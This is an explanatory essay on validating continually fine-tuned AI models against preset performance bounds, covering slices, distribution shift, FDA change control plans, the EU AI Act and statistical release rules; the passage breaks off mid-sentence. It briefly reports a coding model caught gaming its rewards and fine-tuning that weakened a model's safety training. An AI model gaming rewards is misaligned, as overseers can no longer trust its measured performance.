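# Validating continually fine-tuned general-purpose AI models against performance bounds set in advance

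## Models that keep changing and the limits they must keep

A general-purpose AI model is one that people use for many kinds of tasks. Today it is usually a large language model, which might answer a medical question for one person and fix a program for another. Its developer trains it once on a very broad collection of text, then continues training it on smaller, more specialized collections, both before release and for as long as the product is in use. This later training is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so after each round the model may behave differently from the version last tested.

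Changes to a model matter when its developer has promised to keep its performance within a limit. A clinic might accept an assistant only if it answers fewer than one in twenty medical questions wrongly, and a software firm might write a similar figure into a contract. Such a limit, fixed before release, is a performance bound, and validation means showing that the model in service meets it. Continual fine-tuning changes the model, and users' questions usually change too, so one good test is not enough to show that the model still meets the bound.

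### Ways of updating a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest kind of update. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a long survey, give the loss as

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens (word fragments) of the target answer. A token adds more to the loss the less probable the model made it, given everything before it. Small amounts of data can do a lot here. The survey cites one experiment in which 1,000 well-chosen pairs of prompt and answer brought large gains to a model with 65 billion weights, and another in which a limited set of crafted examples badly weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. So nobody can infer from a small training set that the change in behaviour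 was small.

Preference-based fine-tuning uses people's judgements about which answers are better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fine-tunes the language model on examples, trains a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then adjusts the language model to score well with the second model, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation drops the second model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Another variant needs only a yes or no on single answers, which Yang and colleagues note is easier to collect from real users. All of these methods share a problem that *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), describes as a kind of moving target. People judge one model's answers, but training on those judgements produces a different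 model, which may give kinds of answers that nobody judged.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score for the outcome, and training makes the steps that led to good outcomes more likely. This suits work that a program can check, such as code. Developers often use several training methods in sequence. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one example. The company, which makes AI coding tools, started with the open model Kimi K2.5, continued its general training on mostly code, added a short supervised phase and then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real coding sessions.

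Adapters can be trained with any of these signals. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. The update then takes little storage and is easy to remove, but the adapter is tied to one particular base model. In a preprint on a closely related problem, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) cite work by Echterhoff and others (2024) that documented regressions on individual questions when developers updated base models and the adapters built on them.

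The data used to update these models vary in reliability as well as subject matter. Some are users' replies to the model's answers. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a preprint, divides each logged interaction into a task, the assistant's answer and the user's next message. It notes that one such message may imply several changes that hold under different conditions, or may give no reliable ground for changing anything. For example, if a user writes "shorter, and cite the statute", the request for brevity probably applies to most of their questions, while the request for a citation applies only to the legal ones. Logs also contain useless data and sometimes sabotage. To imitate this, *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a preprint on the automatic retraining of small deployed models, uses simulated traffic in which the share of poisoned examples rises from 15% to 25% and then to 40%.

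Documents also go out of date. *CARE*, a technical report from the delivery company Meituan (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), describes retraining a customer-service model on its own failures from periods with different company policies. The team judges each failure by the policy in force when it happened. The same answer can therefore be right in one example and wrong in the next, and the model has to tell which from the policy text in its input. Models are also trained on synthetic tasks, which no user ever brought to the assistant. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many of these as for the previous model. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to write it again, succeeding if the existing tests pass.

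### A new version every five hours

How fast the cycle can turn is clearest from a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on March 26, 2026. (SpaceX bought the company in August, and since November 30 the product has carried the name Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The post describes the loop as it stood in March.)

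Each cycle starts with the checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, that is currently serving users. Software on the user's side records how people respond to its output. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, distils them into rewards, and uses the rewards to calculate and apply an update to all the model's weights. Because the new checkpoint may be worse in unexpected ways, Cursor checks it for significant regressions using evaluation suites that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' interactions with it provide the data for the next round.

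The whole thing takes about five hours. Speed has a technical purpose here: it keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that the model under training is the same one, or nearly the same one, that produced the data. The training signal is noisy even so and needs large batches. In live comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. (Jackson and colleagues also caught the model gaming its rewards.)

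The check for "significant regressions" is the important step for anyone relying on a performance bound. The post does not specify how large a regression must be to count as significant, which kinds of task Cursor checks, or how likely the check is to miss a significant regression. These omissions are understandable in a company blog post, and Cursor may well have such figures internally. But a customer who was promised an error rate could not tell from this description whether a given checkpoint meets that rate, and at full speed the loop would produce more than thirty checkpoints a week.

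### Risk, slices and shift

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss over a distribution $P$ of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$. In Zhao's notation, slightly simplified,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A test can only estimate this rate from a finite number of questions.

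A provider might, for example, offer an assistant that answers medical, legal and programming questions and retrain it every week. For simplicity, we assume that the assistant's true error rates are known.

| Subject | Share of the test | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points |
| Legal | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Programming | 50% | 2% | 1.0 point |
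| All questions | 100% | 3.8% | 3.8 points |

Each subject is a slice, a subset of inputs that the provider defines in advance. The assistant's overall risk is 3.8%, which passes a 5% bound on the average, but its risk on the medical slice is 8%, which fails the same bound. Which result counts depends on what the provider promised.

The version now in service is the incumbent, and this week's newly fine-tuned version, which the provider would like to put in its place, is the candidate. (Jiang and colleagues use "incumbent" differently, for the outside model, GPT-5.4, that their own model is meant to replace.)

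Distribution shift is a difference between testing and use, either in the inputs or in the correct answers to them. Zhao writes the risk in use as the risk in testing plus a term for the change of distribution, $R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. This term can be substantial even when the model has not changed. Suppose the assistant becomes popular with nurses and the mix of questions turns into 50% medical, 30% legal and 20% programming. With the same three error rates, the average is now 5.6%, and the assistant breaks the bound it met before. The correct answers can also change, for example when a new statute changes the answers to legal questions, or when Meituan revises its policies while a version of its customer service model is in use.

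### What a bound has to specify

Two honest people could test the claim "the error rate stays under 5%" and disagree on whether it holds. A usable bound specifies a measure, a population, a threshold, an error probability and a period of validity.

Nobody can say whether a new model is "at least as good" without first specifying the measure, meaning what is counted and how. In Meituan's results, different measures favored different models. After its initial training, the company's model completed many more simulated customer cases than the untuned model it was built on, but it also produced more confirmed failures when reviewers inspected the conversations. After five rounds of updates, its confirmed failure rate was 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was still more accurate in the simulation.

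The population is the set of inputs the provider averages over, and the proportion of each kind. The assistant's population has a 20/30/50 mix of subjects, but inputs differ in more than subject. Zhao describes a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, and actual use can differ from the test in any of these. For example, medical questions written in textbook prose are a different population from medical questions that a worried parent types on a phone.

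The threshold is the number itself, and it must be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the provider can set it to match the candidate model's score.

The error probability is the chance that the procedure declares the bound met when it is not. It is needed because a test uses only a sample of questions. Suppose the provider grades 1,000 questions drawn at random from the mix and finds 38 errors. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make 38 or fewer errors about 4% of the time, so the result narrowly supports a pass if the provider accepts a 5% chance of a wrong one. If the provider instead finds 19 errors in 500 questions, the observed rate is still 3.8%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would make 19 or fewer errors about 13% of the time, so the provider should not declare a pass. The 5% limit on the model's error rate is unrelated to the 5% limit on the chance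 of a wrong pass.

People tend to overlook how long a performance bound remains valid. A bound on one version of a model lapses at the next update, while a bound on the service requires the provider to supply new evidence for every version. Even if the model doesn't change, the evidence becomes outdated as the inputs change. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a preprint, argues that because testing before release has limits, validation should continue afterwards, with production logs used in later rounds.

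With all five parts, the assistant's bound is clumsy to state, but a third party could check it. It might read as follows: "The assistant answers questions drawn from the 20/30/50 mix. Physicians, lawyers and test programs grade the answers against an agreed key, and fewer than 5% are wrong. A model that breaks this limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the procedure. The claim holds for the tested version for up to seven days."

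### Absolute bounds, relative bounds and bounds on the worst cases

That bound is absolute: it compares the model with a fixed number. Many release rules compare it with another version instead. Zhang and colleagues write $q_s(\theta)$ for the expected score of model $\theta$ on slice $s$ (higher is better) and $D_s(\theta) = q_s(\theta) - q_s(\theta_0)$ for its difference from the incumbent $\theta_0$. Each slice has a tolerance $\varepsilon_s$, the loss in score that the provider will put up with. If $\hat\theta$ is whatever model the procedure ends up releasing, they require

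$$\Pr\{\text{some slice } s \text{ has } D_s(\hat\theta) < -\varepsilon_s\} \le \alpha.$$

The probability that the procedure releases a model that is worse than the tolerance on any slice must be at most $\alpha$. This probability is defined over repeated samples of test data, so it is not the probability that this week's model is bad.

Absolute and relative bounds can disagree in both directions. Suppose the relative bound allows an error rate up to one percentage point above the incumbent's, and the absolute limit is 5%. A candidate with 8.5% errors on medical questions, where the incumbent has 8%, passes the relative bound but fails the absolute one. A candidate with 4% errors on programming, double the incumbent's 2%, passes the absolute limit but fails the relative bound. A provider with a contract to meet probably needs absolute bounds, and one whose customers have built their work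 around the current version will want relative bounds too.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a preprint about a small model that trains on tasks it creates, states a relative rule. A candidate must beat its predecessor in a statistical test at the 0.05 level, and its accuracy on the reserved test questions of every earlier release may not drop by more than 0.05. The first 0.05 is an error probability, while the second is a tolerance. As written, the rule sets no error probability for the drop, so it leaves open how sure one must be that the drop is within the tolerance.

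A model's average error rate can also improve while its performance on an important slice of the test gets worse. Suppose a candidate version of the assistant raises medical errors from 8% to 10% and cuts programming errors from 2% to 1%, so that the average error rate falls from 3.8% to 3.7%. A provider that watched only the average would release it. The remedy is to set a separate bound for each slice that matters, which requires enough test questions in every one.

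Rare severe failures need their own bound because they barely change the overall error rate. One answer in 10,000 that gives a lethal dosage raises it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Such failures are also expensive to rule out. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful releases in 4,000 simulated trials, but noted that the 95% interval for the true rate still extended to 0.092%, or nearly one in a thousand. To support a limit of one in 10,000 with a 5% chance of a wrong pass, a provider would need about 30,000 graded answers with no severe failures. Few providers could afford to repeat that test every week for a model that changes weekly.

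### The validation argument

Suppose the provider says on a given day that the deployed assistant meets its bound. That claim follows only if five things are true.

1. The score measures the property named in the bound. If the bound concerns wrong medical answers and the grader marks down only answers that sound unsure, the number is about something else.
2. The test covers the uses named in the bound. A medical test without a single question about children supports no claim about children, however large it is.
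3. The inputs in service match those in the test, or differ in a way that the bound allows for. Somebody has to say which differences those are, and there is a limit to generosity here: as Zhao notes, if the permitted range includes inputs with arbitrary correct answers, no model can satisfy the bound.
4. The version now in service is the one that the provider tested, or differs from it by a measured amount. *A Distributional Framework* suggests measuring the distance between the model's present answers and either those of the previous version or those of the original one. After a year of weekly updates these may be very different distances.
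5. The chance of a wrong pass is small over all the tests and all the versions together. A 5% risk of error in one test is a modest risk. The provider of the assistant takes it 52 times a year.

Each of these five premises can fail while the other four hold, so evidence for one can't replace evidence for another. Using ten times as many test questions makes a wrong pass less likely but doesn't fix a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The inequality of Zhang and colleagues illustrates how much the statistics don't cover. They explicitly restrict it to the scores, slices and test distributions that the provider has specified, and exclude undiscovered slices and future shifts. They also say that it covers one release attempt and does not certify an unlimited series of updates. It therefore supplies the fifth premise for a single release but assumes the first three.

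Continual fine-tuning strains the fourth and fifth premises because it keeps adding versions and tests. It also strains the third, though less obviously. Zhao describes deployed language models as a feedback loop, in which a model's answers influence what its users ask, and fine-tuning then changes the model that will answer them. If the assistant gets better at medical questions, people will ask it more of them, and probably harder ones, so the 20/30/50 mix on which it passed will match its users' questions a little less well each week.

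## Rules that approve changes in advance

When a regulator approves a medical device, it approves one version. If the manufacturer then retrains the software every month, the regulator can review each new version, which is slow, or trust the manufacturer, which soon leaves the approval covering a product that nobody outside the company has examined. To avoid this choice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes together with the device. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan ("change plan" for short) that lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. Once FDA has approved the plan, later versions that keep to it need no new application.

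FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, dates the first ones to 2020, before Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI devices, and the 2025 reissue keeps the same three-part structure. This is guidance, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But if a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can take legal action, including seizure.

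### What a plan contains

The first part is the description of modifications. FDA recommends limiting it to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer had little data. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether software or a person installs them, and whether every hospital gets the same update. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

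The second part, the modification protocol, contains the acceptance criteria. For each change, the manufacturer specifies in advance the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the result that counts as a pass. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Without the comparison to the original, each version could be slightly worse than the one before it and still pass (this problem is discussed in the later section on errors that build up over many updates).

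If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change, but it may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a file was corrupt, but every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but sets no limit on reuse.

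The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device with the device after each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, including the risk of bias, and discusses how the changes affect one another and what they do together. It does this before any of the updates exist, so it has to predict their combined effect.

A good plan specifies the measure, population, threshold and statistical test, which are much of what a performance bound needs. The FDA lets the manufacturer propose most of the numbers, then decides whether to accept them.

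### One change inside the plan and two outside it

The FDA illustrates the rules with hypothetical devices. One is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on more data, provided that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

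FDA's scenario uses letters instead of figures. If, for example, the original model catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer must show statistically that the new version catches more than 88%. Catching 89% of a few dozen episodes would not be enough, because the sample is too small. In FDA's scenario the retrained model passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version without applying to FDA again.

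In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same model under the same plan. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation.

The manufacturer needs a new application here because it wants to claim the ability. FDA's example doesn't address whether the company could release the same weights without making any claim about prediction. This may not matter much for a monitor with one job, but a general-purpose model can gain abilities that its provider never advertises and its users discover.

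A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carried it out. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to grade the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It too must apply again. FDA is protecting the first premise of the validation argument, because a score based on a different reference standard may no longer measure the same property.

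One well-documented case is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its manufacturer updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same absolute targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) as the original, and be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

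### How many devices have a plan

Few AI medical devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan, though the counts conflict. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 1,016 AI devices authorised by the end of 2024, of which only 15 had a plan. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 alone (16.7%). The counts can't both be right if they measure the same thing, since the first also covers 2024. The second study examined each device's public summary, which may explain why it found more. Of its 28 plans, 15 were for radiology, where the software typically does a narrow task on a standard kind of image.

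Sources also disagree about whether any authorised device uses a generative model. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, names a product from UpDoc, cleared by FDA on December 23, 2025, that includes a language model working under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so perhaps the disagreement is about what counts as using generative AI. Both counts of change plans stop a year before that clearance, and they give no example of a plan for a generative device.

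### FDA's questions about generative devices

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA states that the paper does not propose policy changes or address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the paper's ideas for controlling devices after sale may need new powers, while those for design and testing before sale appear to fit existing processes.

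The paper sorts the functions of a device along two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the scale, while advising a patient on changing a basal insulin dose is high, although both only give information. FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk rises. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices.

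FDA models its approach to testing on how doctors qualify. A generative device cannot be tested on every possible question, just as doctors are not examined on every case they might meet, so FDA suggests benchmarks for ten competencies. These include recognising emergencies, calculating doses, performing equally well for different groups of patients, and staying within the device's purpose when users try to use it for something else. Clinical evidence would follow, ranging from tests on past cases to prospective studies. All this testing would be done on the finished device as users will encounter it, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions and safeguards.

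After a change, the manufacturer would test the same competencies again, and a change plan is one way to arrange this. But many generative devices rely on another company's foundation model, the large general-purpose model underneath the product, and that company can update it on its own schedule. The fourth premise of the validation argument, that the version in service is the tested one, can then become false without any action by the manufacturer. FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would detect such updates. It also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could give FDA confidential information, including commitments to announce updates. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to catch a supplier's unannounced changes.

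*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. One important question is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale measures one version on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy makes its money getting such devices to market, but its argument is persuasive for a model that changes often.

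This approach has two difficulties. Patients who use the device suffer the consequences of any failure that monitoring finds. Also, FDA's scheme uses the results from before sale as the baseline for later comparisons, so a limited initial study makes a later decline harder to recognise.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act has a similar but less detailed provision. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must check that their systems meet the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires them to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Carvalho notes that the description must include the technical means of keeping the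 system compliant.

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Carvalho complains that the Act does not clearly define what is substantial, and is partly right, because the definition doesn't specify how much accuracy a system can lose before its compliance is affected, or how specific a planned change must be. A provider might write "regular retraining to maintain performance" and argue that almost anything was foreseen. The FDA closes this gap by asking for acceptance criteria for every change, whereas the AI Act leaves the practical details to guidelines that the European Commission must write under Article 96.

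The Commission has also proposed adding change plans to the EU's medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that, in both the EU and the US, a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer anticipates when applying. Makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. The National Law Review reported that an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

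General-purpose models come under separate rules, and the Commission issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model with more than a third of the computation that trained the original becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties limited to the modification. Almost no fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. The amount of computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, as shown when fine-tuning damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

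Under the guidelines, a model counts as the same model however much further training its original provider gives it. The code of practice that accompanies the rules partly fills this gap for the most capable models, because developers that sign it commit to updating their safety report to the EU's AI Office when further training materially changes what a model can do.

### When developers test again

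Some developers have set similar triggers for themselves, most clearly Anthropic in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to repeating its full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition suits a model that changes in small steps, because it applies even if no single step is large. Version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced this one and took effect on February 24, 2026, is built around documents called Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

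The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and smaller updates whose capabilities grew unexpectedly. The criterion for updates is slightly circular, because OpenAI has to run some tests on an update to find out whether the framework requires testing it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A new version's error rate on medical questions could double without setting off either trigger, so a customer with a performance bound can't rely on these frameworks.

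Developers sometimes hold an update back. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' account, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a planned release because of a test result is some evidence that OpenAI's internal checks have consequences. But an outsider can't tell from the decision how reliable the model would have had to be to pass. Under an FDA change plan, the company would have had to write down the required level before it saw the result.

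### A list of changes for a model without a list of uses

FDA's plans depend on a device's intended use, and the European definition depends partly on a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose assistant has neither in any useful sense, so rules that approve changes in advance are hard to apply to it.

Suppose the provider of the medical, legal and programming assistant writes a change plan anyway. The plan permits weekly retraining on the past week's conversations. In each subject, the candidate's error rate may be at most one percentage point higher than the original version's and the incumbent's. The provider needs new approval to add subjects, connect new tools or change the graders. A clinic could at least learn from the plan how much worse the medical answers may become before the provider has to stop.

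Now suppose that users have started asking about their taxes, and one week's retraining raises the error rate on tax questions from 6% to 15%. The candidate still passes every test. It doesn't break the rule against new subjects either, because users introduced the subject, not the provider. Users of an intensive care monitor can't introduce new subjects in this way. The change doesn't set off the trigger in FDA's example, since the provider never claimed that the assistant was good at tax. The provider could add tax to the plan the following week, but it would always be adding subjects after users had started asking about them.

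The provider could instead list the permitted kinds of training, such as training only adapters, with at most 10,000 new examples at a time. An auditor could easily check such a list, but the clinic would learn very little from it, for the same reason that computation is a poor trigger in the European guidelines.

FDA's competencies are a more promising basis, because a skill such as admitting uncertainty matters in tax as well as in medicine. The approach works if good results on the tested skills predict good answers to untested questions. This is a reasonable assumption for doctors, who rarely forget how to calculate doses after a course in dermatology. But a fine-tuned model can lose an old skill while gaining a new one, so the provider would have to show after each update that the test results still predict those answers. It has no data to show this for subjects outside the test.

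Alternatively, the provider can limit the model to a list of uses by building a product that declines requests outside medicine, law and programming. FDA's competency of staying within the device's purpose and UpDoc's fixed protocol both suggest this approach. A change plan then makes sense again, provided that the model still refuses other requests after each round of training. However, the product no longer does many of the things people want from a general-purpose model.

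Even when the list of uses is fixed, the description of modifications can include little detail if updates are frequent. A plan for Cursor's five-hour cycle might describe the modifications in one sentence, such as "We will retrain all the weights on what users did with the last version." That would be accurate, but it would apply equally to harmless and harmful updates, because nobody knows what the model will learn from the data until users have supplied them. A regulator who approved such a plan would in effect be approving the tests that follow each round of training, including any that check whether the update changed the rest of the model's behaviour.

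## Testing an update before release

Each week the provider of the medical, legal and programming assistant has an incumbent model, a candidate to replace it, and both models' graded answers to the same set of questions. Suppose the provider will accept an error rate up to one percentage point higher than the incumbent's, and the candidate's measured error rate is 0.4 points higher. That result alone doesn't justify releasing the candidate, because it comes from a sample of questions. Across all the questions that users might ask, the candidate could be two points worse than the incumbent, or no worse at all.

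### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules for this decision. Let $\hat D$ be the candidate's measured score minus the incumbent's, where higher scores are better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance and $\sigma$ the standard error of $\hat D$, the typical size of its sampling error. For a 5% error probability, $z$ is 1.645.

- Point estimate: release if $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$.
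- No detected harm: release if $\hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.
- Non-inferiority: release if $\hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.

The no-detected-harm rule and the non-inferiority test differ only by a sign, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the provider releases the candidate unless the data show that it is too much worse than the incumbent, whereas a non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate is not too much worse before the provider can release it.

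In Zhang and colleagues' example, the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points, the standard error is 10 points, and the sampling error is normally distributed. They calculate release probabilities of 0.558 for the no-detected-harm rule and 0.00083 for the non-inferiority test. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

| Rule | Measured difference needed | Chance of release | Chance with a quarter of the data |
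|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −5 points or better | 6.7% | 23% |
| No detected harm | −21.4 points or better | 55.8% | 81% |
| Non-inferiority | +11.4 points or better | 0.083% | 0.83% |

The last column shows the flaw in the no-detected-harm rule. A provider with few test questions will rarely detect harm, so it releases nearly every candidate, and it can make a bad candidate more likely to pass by testing less. Cursor's check for "significant regressions" may be a rule of this kind.

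The point-estimate rule is simple and common. Its tolerance is often zero, so a developer keeps any update that scores higher. Sunaryono's preprint *BRIDGE* (2026) measured how often updates accepted this way fail to improve performance on new data. A program used validation data to pick the best of several updates to a classifier, accepted it if its validation score had risen, and then scored it on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on the new data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates whose validation score had risen by half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points. Selection is part of the cause, because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck.

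Sunaryono's models were conventional classifiers, such as ensembles of decision trees. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), also a preprint, reports a similar result for small language models whose instructions were repeatedly rewritten by a second model. The program kept each rewrite that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 questions. In runs with one real improvement to find, 30% to 42% of the changes it kept were not improvements. In runs with none, it still kept 13 to 21 changes per run.

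### Every slice has to pass

The choice of rule matters more when a performance bound covers many slices. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a candidate is 2.2 points worse than the incumbent on one slice, just beyond the tolerance of 2 points, and 8 points better on the other 31. Each slice has 512 test examples. The candidate passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% of trials, the point-estimate rule in 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

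The rule released the bad candidate in 99.7% of trials partly because it corrects for multiple tests. Testing 32 slices gives 32 chances of a false alarm, so the correction divides the 5% error probability by 32. Each alarm then requires much stronger evidence of harm, so real harm is easier to miss. With a single slice and no correction, the rule still released the bad candidate in 92.7% of trials.

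A non-inferiority test needs no such correction if the provider releases a candidate only when it passes on every slice. Suppose the candidate's true performance on medical questions is worse than the test allows. It then has at most a 5% chance of passing the medical test. Requiring it to pass the legal and programming tests as well can only lower its chance of release. The same is true for any number of slices, whether or not their results are related.

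Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, prove a general version for any set of limits that must all hold. For each limit, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the model in fact breaks the limit. The tester then compares only the largest p-value with the permitted error probability:

$$\text{release only if } \max_s p_s \le \alpha.$$

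Adding slices makes the test more likely to reject a good candidate, because one unlucky slice is enough to fail it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was one point better on every slice, again with 512 examples in each. It passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed essentially every time, even with 32 slices. So a provider can add slices without weakening the protection against bad updates, but it will need more examples in each slice or it will reject many good updates.

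### Searching for a candidate that passes

Testing many candidates requires a correction, because the provider needs only one to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each slightly too bad to release, and tested every one at the 5% level. If the provider released any candidate that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials.

Learn then Test treats this search as testing many hypotheses at once, and offers two solutions. The provider can divide the 5% error probability by the number of candidates and test each candidate at that lower level, which reduced harmful releases to 3.0% in the simulation. Or it can order the candidates before seeing any test results, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The second method is valid because a bad candidate can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

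For weekly updates, the simplest approach is probably to separate choosing a candidate from testing it. The provider compares as many candidates as it likes on development data, chooses one, and tests only that one on audit data, which it has not used to train or choose any candidate. If the candidate fails, the current model stays in service. A version adjusted in response to the failure would be partly fitted to the audit data, so testing it requires either new audit data or a plan for repeated testing that the provider fixed in advance.

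Sunaryono's method, BRIDGE, is for developers who can't spare separate audit data. It divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. The developer accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a set margin. On 11 of Sunaryono's datasets, this cut the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement from 19.1% to 1.1%. However, the method's statistical bound applies to the share of bad updates across many tasks, not to the particular model a provider is about to release, so it doesn't replace a performance bound.

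### How much data proof takes

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real but very small neural networks that read handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice, and the tolerance was three points. To make candidates, they trained an incumbent further, on either five of the digits or all ten, and blended the old and new weights. The candidates were slightly more accurate than the incumbent on average, but every one failed the test, so the procedure kept the incumbent in all ten runs.

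The runs had only 35 to 37 audit examples per digit. The test used Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that assumes only that each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. With 36 examples, its margin of error is

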